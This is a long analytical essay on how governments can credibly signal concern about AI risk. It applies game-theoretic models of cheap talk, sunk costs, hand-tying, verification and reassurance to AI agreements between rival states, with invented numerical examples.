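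General warnings about AI do not meet that condition, because no rival arms itself against a country for calling AI dangerous. A government would take a much greater risk by telling a rival that it would treat an attempt to build superhuman AI as a threat to its survival, since the rival might speed up or hide the work. Such a message would be good evidence of fear, though perhaps fear of the rival rather than of AI escaping human control. A rival's reaction can also discourage honest admissions of fear more than false ones. If the rival responds by holding out for better terms, a concerned state suffers more than an unconcerned one because it needs the agreement more.

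Private channels may help because they make it easier for a state to concede. Shuhei Kurizaki showed in *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) that a private threat can work as well as a public one, since the other side can concede without humiliation at home. This matters only if publicity would make conceding harder, which is plausible for AI because a government could more easily delay a model if its public never learned that a rival had asked it to. Private talks also exclude the investors and foreign publics a government may be trying to impress. However, an unconcerned state that wants its rival to slow down has as much reason to feign concern in private as in public. Outside observers also usually hear of private messages late, or from someone with a stake in how they are reported.

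An unreliable messenger can sometimes make private talk more honest. Blume and colleagues describe Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time and that the sender releases in only one of two situations. A listener who receives nothing cannot tell whether the pigeon got lost or was never sent, and this doubt can make honesty worthwhile for the sender when it would not be with a reliable messenger. A mediator who passed on only some of what it heard could do the same for two governments, but both would have to trust it to follow the agreed rule.

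Speaking to several audiences at once can also make a government more truthful. Farrell and Gibbons developed this idea in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989). Wolitzky explains that public talk can be truthful when the speaker wants to mislead two listeners in opposite directions. Suppose a government wants foreign governments to overestimate its concern by 0.2 and its own investors to underestimate it by 0.1, and cares equally about both. In private, it could send either audience at most two distinct credible messages. In public, it can send three, because both audiences form the same estimate and only its average bias of 0.05 matters. Opposite differences in bias also offset each other in *Who Says What* (2026), a model of talk in networks. But if one audience's interests are very different from the speaker's, public talk can become babbling, which conveys no information, even when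 private talk with the other audience would have been informative.

Governments face opposed audiences over AI, since a warning that pleases foreign safety officials may alarm domestic firms that want to release products quickly. But this makes a warning more credible only if both audiences hear the same words. A ministry can publish a warning in English and keep it out of the domestic press, and the Chinese AI safety association has no website in Chinese, so it could speak to foreigners without much of an audience at home. A statement can also damage relations with an audience the speaker did not have in mind. CSET gives the example of American advocacy of "democratic AI", which risks a rift with partners who do not share those principles.

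### Questions to put to a statement

Whether an unconcerned state would make the same statement depends on what it expects to happen next. At a summit, almost any government can say that AI might threaten humanity, because nobody will ask it to do anything as a result. Even a seemingly much stronger signal, such as an offer to open its largest data centres to inspectors if a rival does the same, could come from an unconcerned state that was sure the rival would refuse. An observer should therefore ask how likely the rival was to accept, and what the state would have had to give up if the rival had accepted.

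*Does the speaker lose anything with any audience by saying it?* As with the testing rule, what matters is how much more an unconcerned state would lose than a concerned one. A leader who tells the country's AI companies that some models will have to wait may lose their support, and if he is unconcerned, he doesn't value the safety he gets in return. A leader already in conflict with those companies would lose less by saying it, so the same words would be weaker evidence of concern.

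*Was it meant for foreigners or for the state's own officials?* A leader who misleads officials about the danger will get policies that don't fit the real danger. This is close to the case in which Sally has no reason to lie, so an instruction to a ministry deserves more weight than the same sentence in a press release for foreigners. Agencies' reports to leaders are less reliable, because an agency can exaggerate a danger to win a larger budget. Governments also know that foreigners read their official documents, and can publish guidance to officials partly for foreign readers. When a government addresses both audiences, an observer can compare the texts. If a warning about loss of control appears in the English version of a plan but not in the version that officials must carry out, the government probably meant it for foreigners.

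## Hand-tying and sunk costs

A government that expects others to doubt its words can attach a cost to them. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways to do this. Leaders can sink costs by paying immediately for something such as a troop mobilisation, whatever they do later. Or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty that they face only if they break their word. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces hand-tying to the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied in the 1950s how the United States could make its threats of war believable.

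### Audience costs

The most studied kind of hand-tying relies on audience costs, the penalty a leader suffers at home or abroad for going back on a public commitment. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis in which two leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who keeps escalating eventually reaches a point where backing down would be worse than fighting, and one who cares little about the dispute will usually back down before then. Each side therefore learns how much the other cares from how long the other holds out.

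In this model, observable military strength has no direct effect on who backs down once a crisis has begun, probably because both sides took it into account before entering. The outcome depends instead on which leader would suffer more for retreating. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states, because democratic leaders face stronger domestic audiences.

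### Fearon's 1997 game

In the later game, a defender holds a prize that a challenger may try to take. Each knows how much it values the prize but not how much the other does. The defender chooses how large a signal to send, and the challenger observes it and decides whether to challenge. If the challenger does, the defender either fights or concedes. The defender incurs a sunk cost in every outcome, but it incurs a hand-tying penalty only if it concedes.

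Suppose, with invented numbers, that a challenger and a defender dispute a piece of territory. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and a war costs each side 30. The defender has a 40% chance of valuing the territory at 100, in which case it expects 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20 from a war and is willing to fight. Otherwise it values the territory at 40, expects −10 from a war, and would rather concede and get 0. One challenger in five values the territory at 100 and will challenge even if war is certain. The other four value it at 40 and will challenge only if they think the defender is less than 80% likely to fight.

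| | No signal available | Sunk cost of 32 | Penalty of 15 for conceding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a willing defender | 20 | 52 | 84 |
| Payoff to an unwilling defender | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Average payoff | 8 | 20.8 | 51.6 |
| Chance of war | 40% | 8% | 20% |

Without signals, every challenger challenges, because the defender is only 40% likely to fight. If a payment of 32 convinces challengers that the defender will fight, four in five stay away. A willing defender then gets 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 − 32 = 52. An unwilling defender would get 0.8 × 40 − 32 = 0, no more than it gets by paying nothing, so it has no reason to copy the signal. War breaks out only when a willing defender meets one of the challengers that the signal does not deter.

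With a penalty of 15, an unwilling defender would lose 15 by conceding and 10 by fighting, so it would fight. Four in five challengers stay away, whatever they believe about how much the defender values the territory. The commitment is worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 10 = 30 to an unwilling defender, so willing and unwilling defenders both make it.

Fearon's first result is that leaders never bluff with either signal, meaning they never send one and then fail to respond to a challenge. Suppose some unwilling defenders paid a sunk cost of 20, hoping to look willing. Challengers would partly discount the payment. A willing defender could then pay slightly more than 32, which no unwilling defender would pay even if it convinced every challenger. By the intuitive criterion, challengers should treat this larger payment as proof of willingness. Willing defenders would switch to it, so challengers would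 know that anyone who paid only 20 was bluffing.

To bluff by tying its hands, an unwilling defender would need a penalty for backing down that is small enough, say 5, that it would rather accept the penalty than fight. But a defender that intends to fight never incurs the penalty, so it has no reason to choose a small one. The unwilling defender also does better with a penalty of 15, because that deters most challengers and 5 may not.

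His second result is that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands creates a greater risk of war. They do better because they incur no penalty if no one challenges, and because unwilling defenders can tie their hands too. Their doing so also raises the risk of war, because defenders who would have conceded are now committed to fight, and some of them meet a determined challenger. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, calls the outcome "war with regret". He adds that a public threat may also put the opponent's honour at stake, so that two states that would both have conceded in private end up fighting.

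Fearon acknowledged that real leaders sometimes bluff, and called this a puzzle for his theory. One possible reason is that leaders can't choose the exact size of the penalty for backing down, and neither side knows how large it is until someone backs down.

### A credible promise from an unconcerned state

In the example, the sunk cost makes challengers certain that the defender values the territory highly. The penalty leaves them only 40% sure, as they were at the start, but still deters them. Hand-tying can make a commitment credible by changing what the state will want to do later, while revealing little about what it cares about. Here it shows that the defender values the territory at about 7 or more, since a defender that valued it less would not accept even a one-in-five risk of war to keep it.

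A sunk cost can only reveal how much a state already cares about an issue. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that by the last chance to avoid war, the state has already spent the money and can't recover it whether or not it fights, so the expense cannot affect its choice.

These models concern threats, while most commitments about AI are promises of restraint. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, treats the two as different signalling problems. A state that bargains by threats wants its aims to look less compatible with its rival's than they are, while a state that offers reassurance wants to show that they are compatible. The distinction between changing a state's incentives and revealing its type still applies to promises. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, shows this with a model in which one state joins an agreement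 and another decides whether to cooperate.

To apply her model to AI, suppose that a government signs an agreement to limit dangerous AI development, and that a rival then decides whether to limit its own. If the rival limits its development, the government gains 10 by breaking the agreement. Keeping it is worth 7 to a concerned government and 3 to an unconcerned one. The rival gains 4 if the government keeps the agreement and loses 4 if the government breaks it, so it will limit its own development only if it is more than 50% sure that the government will comply. It starts out 40% sure that the government is concerned.

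| Penalty for cheating | Cost of joining | Who would comply | Rival's belief that a signatory is concerned | Does the rival cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Neither type | 40% | No |
| 5 | 0 | Concerned type only | 40% | No |
| 8 | 0 | Both types | 40% | Yes |
| 5 | 6 | Concerned type only | 100% | Yes |
| 0 | 6 | Neither type | Nobody joins | No |

A penalty of 8 reduces the gain from cheating to 2, so even an unconcerned government complies. The rival can cooperate safely while still thinking the government is probably unconcerned. A penalty of 5 restrains only a concerned government. Both types still sign because signing is free, so the rival learns nothing from the signature and stays out.

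Adding a cost of 6 to join solves this problem. An unconcerned government could get at most 5 by joining and cheating, so it stays out, while a concerned one gets 7 − 6 = 1. Martin calls the range of joining costs that works a "sweet spot", here between 5 and 7. Above 7, even concerned governments stay out. Without a penalty for cheating, the joining cost fails because both types would cheat for 10. Both would therefore join despite the cost of 6, and the rival would trust neither.

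Martin thinks most international institutions can impose only weak penalties, and notes that states abandon about a quarter of their alliance commitments in wartime. AI agreements are unlikely to do better at first, so a government that wants others to trust its commitment may have to accept some cost when it joins, such as building an inspection system before it gets anything in return.

An observer who wants to know whether Beijing or Washington will keep a particular promise should look first at the penalty for breaking it. The penalty is weak evidence of what either government would do about dangers the promise doesn't cover, or after the agreement expires. To judge that, the observer needs evidence of the government's type, meaning whether it is concerned about catastrophic AI risk. A sunk cost that an unconcerned government would not have incurred is better evidence of this than a heavy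 penalty that both types would accept.

### Instalment and reducible costs

Quek noticed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ both in when the cost is incurred and in whether it depends on the signaller's later conduct. A sunk cost is incurred immediately, regardless of later conduct, while a hand-tying penalty is incurred later and depends on that conduct. Varying these two features separately gives four kinds of cost, which Quek tested in survey experiments.

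| | Same cost whatever the state does later | Cost depends on whether the state keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| **Falls due now** | *Sunk cost:* building a laboratory to test AI models | *Reducible cost:* buying inspection equipment that pays for itself only if the state honours an agreement |
| **Falls due later** | *Instalment cost:* running the laboratory for years under a contract the state cannot leave | *Hand-tying:* a penalty for allowing the release of an untested model |

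Quek's example of an instalment cost is the maintenance of an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost. Quek puts the special infrastructure for nuclear weapons at existing allied airbases at $384 million in total, and estimates that each base costs about $260 million a year to maintain. An observer who counted only the construction would miss most of the expense. Before construction starts, however, the state has only said it will pay, even for the building work.

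A state cannot always escape these later payments, because dismantling a base, for example, may cost more than keeping it. But Quek argues that where a state can stop paying, an instalment cost creates a new commitment problem, and the state may need to tie its hands to make the payments credible. Suppose a government announces an AI safety institute with a budget of 10 a year for five years. A concerned government expects to pay 50, while an unconcerned one that plans to close the institute after the first year expects to pay 10. The announcement then costs the unconcerned government less, whereas a signal of concern should cost it more.

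A reducible cost is one that a state incurs at once and partly recovers if it keeps its word. Quek describes three ways this can happen in a military crisis. A state may buy weapons that it would have to buy anyway if it fought. It may take precautions that make a war less damaging, as President Kennedy did during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis when he evacuated the families of American personnel from Guantánamo. Or a government may raise taxes for defence and lose popularity, then regain it if a war shows that it was right.

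Reducible costs change incentives as well as revealing information. In the territorial example, suppose an unwilling defender pays 11 in advance and will get it all back if it fights. Conceding would leave it at −11 and fighting at −10, so it fights. Unlike a hand-tying penalty, the 11 is also lost if no one challenges. A government could do something similar with AI by redesigning its data centres at great expense so that foreign inspectors could check them. If it kept an agreement, a rival's restraint would make up for some of the expense, but if it cheated and the agreement collapsed, the money would be wasted.

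### One act can carry several costs

Most real acts fall into more than one of the four kinds. Military mobilisation was the standard example of a sunk cost, but Slantchev argues that it also ties a state's hands, because prepared forces are more likely to win, which makes fighting more attractive than backing down.

Slantchev's lecture notes give a numerical example. A weak challenger gets −10 by conceding and −15 by fighting a tough defender. Mobilising lowers both payoffs by 7, to −17 and −22, so it would still concede. But if better preparation adds 10 to its payoff from war, fighting yields −12 and it would rather fight. The mobilisation also lowers the defender's payoff from war against this challenger by 10, from −1 to −11. The defender gets −10 by conceding, so it now backs down. He describes this as the challenger tying its own hands and untying the defender's.

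Combining hand-tying with sunk costs changes Fearon's result that leaders do not bluff. In Slantchev's 2005 model, they sometimes do. A state may mobilise enough to frighten its opponent but too little to make fighting worthwhile for itself. Unlike a larger audience cost, extra troops are expensive even for a state that means to fight.

A national body for testing AI models could likewise combine several costs. The money for its building is a sunk cost. The money for its equipment is a reducible cost if the government has promised to carry out later tests, because the equipment makes those tests cheaper. Its staff may complain publicly if ministers ignore a failed test, which ties the government's hands somewhat. But a large state computing centre built for safety research could also train more powerful models. Like mobilised troops, it changes what the state can do, and it may make racing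 more attractive.

### How CSET sorts AI measures

CSET sorts measures that governments and companies might take by the four kinds of cost. This is a useful start, but most of the measures fit their category only under conditions that an observer would have to check.

| Measure | CSET's category | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models | Hand-tying | Whether someone can see a breach and punish it |
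| Licensing and registration rules for algorithms | Sunk cost | Whether the state can repeal them, and who bears the expense |
| Large investments in testing facilities | Sunk cost | Whether the state has spent the money or only announced it |
| Continuing verification, and systems to account for AI chips in data centres | Instalment cost | Whether the state can switch them off |
| Research on more interpretable models, whose workings people can understand | Reducible cost | Whether the state recovers the money only by keeping its word |

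CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will lose something if it backs down or fails to carry out a promise or threat. This definition fits hand-tying well but excludes sunk costs, which the sender bears even if it keeps its word.

Policy statements are the most doubtful of these signals. A statement that a government will "promote safe AI" ties no one's hands, because no later act would clearly break it. A commitment to block the release of any model until an outside body has tested it for help with biological weapons can tie a government's hands, because allowing an untested release would be a clear breach. But someone must notice the release and care enough to punish the government. Otherwise the commitment is cheap talk, however public it is. Similarly, a vote in an international body can embarrass a government that later acts against the text, but only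 if the text is specific about what governments should do.

Licensing rules are better described as instalment costs. A government pays once to set up a register, but most of the cost comes later and falls on companies, and the government can end it fairly easily by repealing the rules. As with the testing rule, an unconcerned state may also adopt licensing rules to gain control over its companies.

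Chip accounting may matter more for the visibility it gives others than for its cost. If a government promises not to train models above a certain size, records of where its chips are and how it uses them make a breach easier to detect. The system could make the promise much more credible even if it is inexpensive to run, because it allows others to penalise a breach.

Interpretability research is a reducible cost only if its benefits depend on the state's later conduct. If the research produces better products whether or not the state keeps any promise, the state recovers some of its investment either way. A state unconcerned about catastrophic risk might fund the research for that reason alone.

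### Audiences that would punish a broken promise

Authoritarian governments can also use hand-tying, because an autocrat has a domestic audience too. Slantchev describes it as a small group, such as generals or heads of the secret police, whose support the ruler needs and who may kill him as well as depose him. Quek cites work by Jessica Weeks and others that finds audience costs in authoritarian states as well as democracies. The lack of voters is therefore not enough reason to trust Chinese promises about AI less than American ones.

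The threat of punishment by elites makes a leader's promise more credible only if those elites have a reason to punish the leader and a way to coordinate, and foreign governments can see that they could do it. Visibility is probably the hardest condition for China to meet. Even if senior officials would turn against a leader who broke an AI agreement, outsiders might not know it, and a penalty they don't know about can't reassure them. Slantchev notes that an autocrat may likewise doubt that voters constrain a democratic leader, and so dismiss a real commitment.

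Voters and generals may not want their leader to keep a promise about AI. A leader who threatens a rival and then retreats looks weak, and both groups may resent it. But an audience that wants its country to win may be pleased if the leader promises a rival to hold back AI and then presses ahead, and some people might even punish the leader for keeping the promise. Fearon's argument that democracies signal more credibly therefore applies to restraint on AI only if voters care more about the danger, or about their government's honesty, than about being ahead.

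Foreign audiences can punish both kinds of government. Allies can refuse to supply technology, and a rival can end its own restraint. These penalties do not require elections, but foreigners must find out what the state has done.

### What others must be able to see

In the example based on Martin's model, a penalty of 8 made both types comply, but this assumed that the rival would discover every breach. If it discovers only half, the expected penalty is 4 and cheating is worth 10 − 4 = 6. Keeping the agreement is worth 7 to a concerned government and 3 to an unconcerned one, so only the concerned government complies. A concerned government complies if the chance of discovery is above 37.5%, while an unconcerned one complies only if it is above 87.5%. Weak verification can therefore be enough only for a state that others already trust.

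False accusations make the requirement stricter, because deterrence depends on how much more likely a cheating state is to be penalised than an honest one. If a government that kept its word had a 10% chance of being penalised anyway, an unconcerned government would comply only if the chance of discovering a real breach were above 97.5%.

Larger penalties could make up for poor detection. With a penalty of 20 and no false accusations, a 35% chance of discovery would be enough to restrain even the unconcerned government. But Martin suggests that states avoid very strong penalties because the benefits of cooperation vary. A government that faced a heavy penalty in a year when cooperation brought it little benefit might leave the agreement altogether. This concern applies strongly to AI because, within months, a new technique could sharply change how much a government gives up by observing a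 limit.

Promises about AI differ greatly in how easily others can check them. If a government promises to publish a test report by June, anyone can see in July whether it has. If it promises not to train a very large model, others need to know where its chips are and how it is using them. If it promises to keep AI systems under human control, observers may not agree on what counts as a breach. The technical checks Dong proposes would help most with promises like the one about training, where a breach is well defined but hidden. Until such checks are ready, these promises tie a state's hands less than their wording suggests.

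Better verification also has drawbacks for the state that accepts it. CSET notes that transparency for signalling can conflict with protecting privacy and security. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn how its owner trains the permitted ones. A concerned government might refuse inspections for this reason, so a refusal is weaker evidence of bad faith when the checks would expose a lot. Intelligence agencies can sometimes detect a breach without inspectors, but they may not want to reveal how they know, and an audience that hasn't seen the evidence may not punish the breach.

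### Who pays, when, and who can cancel the penalty

Suppose a government passes a law banning the release of AI models that fail a test of whether they help with biological weapons, with large fines for companies that break it. The government presents the law abroad as proof that it will restrain its industry.

An observer should first ask whose hands the law ties. The fines bind the companies, not the government, as do fines under the European Union's AI Act. If ministers tell the regulator to ignore a failed test, they face no consequences unless voters, party rivals or foreign governments react. The law is therefore good evidence of what the companies will do while the government wants it enforced, but weaker evidence that the government will continue to want it enforced.

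The timing of the penalty matters because the person who breaks a promise may not be the one punished for it. A minister who expects to leave office within a year may care little about a scandal three years away. The problem is worse if breaking the promise makes the state powerful enough to escape the penalty. It is therefore safer to rely on costs that the state bears before it gains that power.

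The observer also has to ask what evidence would trigger the penalty and who holds that evidence. A government can keep a failed test secret if only its own regulator sees the results. Hiding a failure is harder if a foreign body runs some of the tests, or if the law requires the results to be published before a system is released. The law's reporting rules may therefore be its most useful detail for the observer, though they attract much less attention than the size of the fines.

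A government may be able to cancel the penalty for breaking its promise by repealing the law, granting an exemption or dismissing the regulator. Cancelling it may be embarrassing, in which case the real penalty is the embarrassment rather than the fine. A penalty imposed by another state is harder to cancel. For example, a rival that has slowed its own AI in return can punish a breach by speeding up again. That threat is credible if the rival would want to speed up anyway, but less so if the rival is also concerned about AI risk and thinks a renewed race would endanger its own people.

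## Costly reassurance

Unlike a government making threats, a government that offers to hold back its AI has to convince its rival that it is harmless, and its restraint may leave it vulnerable if the rival presses ahead. Reassurance is the attempt to earn a rival's trust in this situation, usually by making a concession. The theory comes from the study of arms races, in which states that only wanted to be safe could still frighten one another.

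### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explained that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping. But the same navy could raid other countries' coasts, cut off their trade and isolate their colonies, so those countries had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended.

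He compared the problem to Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters will eat well if they all help to trap a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, yet each will stay at his post only if he expects the others to stay. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, by contrast, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A state often can't tell which of these games its rival is playing.

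Fear can also keep a state from considering mutual restraint. In 1903, a British army memo compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It recommended building but, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, which strongly biased the analysis.

AI plausibly creates a security dilemma too. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help a state repair its own networks or break into a rival's. The rival sees a more capable model and has to guess how the state will use it.

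### How much trust restraint requires

The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed the theory of reassurance in articles from 1997 onwards and in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. He calls a state trustworthy if it would rather return a rival's cooperation than exploit it, and untrustworthy if it would rather exploit it. Suppose two states must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race to build more powerful AI or to hold back. The table gives invented payoffs for each type of state.

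| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | −4 |
| State races | 3 if trustworthy, 6 if untrustworthy | 0 |

An untrustworthy state always races, because racing gets it 6 rather than 4 if its rival holds back, and 0 rather than −4 if its rival races. A trustworthy state wants to do whatever its rival does. If p is the probability that the rival will hold back, holding back is worth 4p − 4(1 − p) and racing is worth 3p, so holding back is at least as good as racing only if p is 0.8 or more.

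Two trustworthy states that are each 70% sure the other is trustworthy will therefore race. Each expects 1.6 from holding back and 2.1 from racing. When both race, they each get 0, but they would each have got 4 if both had held back. A state that is certain its rival is trustworthy may still race if it thinks the rival doubts it, because that doubt will lead even a trustworthy rival to race.

Jervis lists several changes that make cooperation more likely. In the example, if the loss from holding back against a racer were 1 instead of 4, a trustworthy state would need to be only 50% sure that its rival was trustworthy too. Jervis contrasts Britain after the Napoleonic Wars, which could wait for an aggressor to show itself, with Austria, which had strong neighbours on all sides and could not safely wait. A government's willingness to hold back therefore depends heavily on whether it thinks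 it could recover from falling behind in AI. Supporters of a crash programme to build the American hydrogen bomb thought the United States could not recover from a Soviet lead, and a government that thinks the same about AI will need to trust its rival a great deal before it slows down.

Reassurance tries to raise the rival's confidence above the 80% threshold without changing the threshold.

### A concession that a deceiver would refuse

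Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. A concession earns trust if it is small enough for a trustworthy state to risk but too large for an untrustworthy one.

Suppose everyone knows the rival is trustworthy, but the rival is only 40% sure that the state is. Unless something changes, the rival will race, so the state will race too and get 0, whether or not it is trustworthy. If a concession made the rival certain that the state was trustworthy, the rival would hold back. A trustworthy state would then hold back as well and get 4, while an untrustworthy one would race and get 6.

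A concession that lowers both types' payoffs by the same amount cannot separate them, because the deceiver gains more from being trusted. If the concession lowered each type's payoff by 3, both would make it to be trusted, so the rival would learn nothing from it and keep racing. If it lowered each payoff by 5, only the deceiver would gain enough from trust to make it.

A concession that lowers a trustworthy state's payoff by 2 and an untrustworthy state's by 7 separates them. Only the trustworthy state would gain by making it, since it would get 4 − 2 = 2 and the untrustworthy state would get 6 − 7 = −1. Any concession would work if it lowered the trustworthy state's payoff by less than 4 and the untrustworthy state's by more than 6.

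An untrustworthy government can lose more from a concession than a trustworthy one would, if the concession takes away something that only the untrustworthy government planned to use. For example, a government might close a secret programme to build AI that could disable a rival's nuclear forces, and let the rival confirm the closure. Either kind of government would lose 2 because inspectors would learn some of its secrets. An untrustworthy government would also lose 5 of the 6 it hoped to gain by exploiting its lead.

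Jervis made a similar argument about weapons. If the arms that protect a country differ from those that threaten its neighbours, a state that wants only to defend itself can buy just the first kind. Peaceful states can then recognise one another, and they get some warning when another state prepares to attack. In January 1939, Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any group of countries to attack successfully, and asked what more arms could be for.

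However, aggressors need defences too. Jervis cites the German foreign minister's 1936 remark that once Germany had fortified its western border, France would be unable to enter and the countries of Central Europe would change their foreign policies. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield. AI is probably harder to classify as offensive or defensive than fortifications or air defences. Patell and Guest note that even a system with no obviously threatening abilities could speed up research in general, which might produce weapons. An observer may therefore learn more from which projects a government gives up, and whether anyone can confirm it, than from which projects it calls defensive.

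### Starting with smaller stakes

So far only one state's motives have been in doubt, but rivals usually distrust each other. A state that makes a concession then also risks exploitation by its rival. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes Kydd's answer, a game in which two states, each unsure of the other's type, face the same choice twice. The first round is a scaled version of the second, and each state sees the other's first choice before making its second.

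If the states already trust each other and little is at stake in the first round, trustworthy and untrustworthy states both cooperate at first, and the untrustworthy ones defect when the stakes rise. If the states distrust each other, the outcome depends on how much the first round matters. If it matters too much, neither risks cooperating. If it matters too little, untrustworthy states sometimes cooperate so that they can exploit the other side later, which makes cooperation only partly credible. When the stakes are between these two levels, only trustworthy states cooperate.

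Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another, doubt that this range exists in practice. They argue that a frightened state will find any meaningful concession too dangerous, while in safer conditions a hostile state will make the concession as well. Yoder and Haynes call this the "Goldilocks problem". Kydd replied that trustworthy states can find a suitable first step "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", if they make it smaller when trust is lower.

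In Yoder and Haynes's version, a trustworthy state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting its rival, while an untrustworthy state gets 1 and 2, respectively. Either type gets −1 if its rival exploits it and 0 if both defect. If each side starts out 20% sure that the other is trustworthy, the first round must be worth between 40% and 67% as much as the second. At 10% trust, the range is 20% to 25%, and it continues to narrow and move down as trust falls, but never disappears.

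In the AI example, with 40% trust, the first round separates the types completely only if it is worth between 75% and 80% of the second. Below about 36% trust, no first step of any size does so, because a successful deceiver gets 6 in the second round, while a trustworthy state that earns trust gets only 4. In Yoder and Haynes's version, both get 2. Kydd's optimistic conclusion therefore depends on the deceiver's gain being modest. If governments expect AI to give the winner lasting dominance, very distrustful rivals may be unable to take the kind of first step his theory recommends.

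### A state about to gain decisive superiority

Patell and Guest study the case in which a deceiver would gain the most. They suppose that the United States might acquire AI powerful enough to let it impose its will on other countries indefinitely, which they call a decisive strategic advantage. They think it far from clear that this is possible. But a rival that believed it was possible might attack pre-emptively unless the United States could reassure it.

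The model inverts Fearon's 1997 game, in which a defender tries to show that it will fight. Here, State A tries to show that it will not exploit decisive superiority if it gains it. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A first chooses how large a signal to send. State B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would end the game. If B does not attack, A gains decisive superiority and decides whether to exploit it. The payoffs below use invented numbers in place of the model's letters and exclude the cost of any signal.

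| Outcome | Restrained A | Aggressive A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B starts a preventive war | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| A exploits its superiority | 0 | 50 | −100 |
| A does not exploit it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B will attack if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that A will exploit its superiority, since a 10% chance of losing 100 is as bad as a war. Suppose B will attack unless A reassures it.

A sunk cost cannot show that A is restrained here, because an aggressive A would match any cost that a restrained A would accept. A restrained A would accept a cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would accept up to 60, because it would avoid the war and also gain 50. Patell and Guest find that instalment costs fail for the same reason.

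Hand-tying can prevent the war, but like the agreement in Martin's model, it usually doesn't reveal A's type. Both types of A would accept a penalty of 50 or more for exploiting A's superiority, and B could then safely stay at peace. If the penalty were only 30, an aggressive A would make the promise, wait and then break it.

Hand-tying separates the types only if an aggressive state prefers a war now to a binding promise. Patell and Guest show that this can happen if the state fears the consequences of leaving its superiority unused, for instance because B might catch up. Suppose it values this danger at −15 and the penalty for breaking the promise is 65. If it makes the promise, it gets −15 whether it keeps its word or breaks it. Refusing brings a war, which it values at −10, so it refuses. A restrained state still makes the promise, so refusing reveals that a state is aggressive. But a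 government that expects to dominate the world soon would have to be unusually pessimistic to choose a war with a rival that can still hurt it.

Patell and Guest consider reducible costs more promising than most, because such costs do not rely on voters or allies to punish a broken promise. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. A deposit of money would work less well, since an aggressive state could wait until it was repaid and then attack. But a state with overwhelming power might take its chips back by force, unless the host destroyed them as soon as it noticed the attack.

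A government could also try to remove its own option of attacking. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked, and missiles that switch themselves off over a rival's territory. If such limits worked, a rival would not need to know the owner's type. But it would still have to confirm that every weapon had these limits, that nobody could deceive the sensors, and that the owner was not building other weapons in secret.

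### Why present conduct may not reassure

Patell and Guest identify two difficulties that advanced AI makes worse. One, the power-shift problem, is that a signal has to work even after the state has become much stronger. A penalty of 50 is enough to restrain an aggressive state while exploiting its superiority is worth 50, but not if AI raises that value to 500. Money is an especially poor safeguard because a sum that is painful today may be trivial to an economy that AI has multiplied. They suggest that a deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

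The type-shift problem is that a restrained state may become aggressive before it gains superiority. Its leaders may be replaced through ordinary turnover, or the prospect of dominance may change what leaders want. Suppose a signal has convinced B beyond doubt that A is restrained today. B will still attack if there is more than a 10% chance that A will turn aggressive and exploit its position.

Patell and Guest apply the problem of changing aims to hand-tying as well, which seems too pessimistic under their own model. A penalty larger than an aggressive state's gain restrains the state whether it was aggressive from the start or became so later. The promise fails only if new leaders want dominance enough to accept the penalty, or can escape it. Changing aims are a greater problem for evidence about a state's character, because that evidence describes the leaders who produced it. Regular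 talks can help by providing newer evidence, although Patell and Guest acknowledge that these are mostly cheap talk.

They answer both problems by arguing that a real adversary would be less certain than B. It might doubt that decisive superiority is possible, that the United States will achieve it first, or that the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. If B puts the probabilities of these three things at 50%, 40% and 60%, the chance of the worst outcome is 12%, slightly above the 10% at which B would attack. To prevent an attack, the United States would need to lower B's estimate of the third from 60% to just under 50%. If B were certain of the first two, that estimate would have to fall below 10%. B would also be less frightened by superiority it expected to be temporary, because a promise would have to hold only until B caught up.

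This makes modest measures more useful than the strict model suggests, but they will reassure a rival less if AI progress convinces it that superiority is possible and that the United States is close to it. The safest time to build trust is probably while governments are still unsure how powerful AI will become, although they may see little need for it at that stage.

### Good intentions and fear of AI

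Patell and Guest define restraint as not threatening the survival of particular countries, and note that this may differ from protecting humanity as a whole. A government could have no wish to dominate anyone and still dismiss the risk of losing control of AI, while another could want dominance but fear that a race would produce systems nobody could control. A rival mostly wants to know a state's intentions, which is a different question from whether the state is concerned about catastrophic AI risk.

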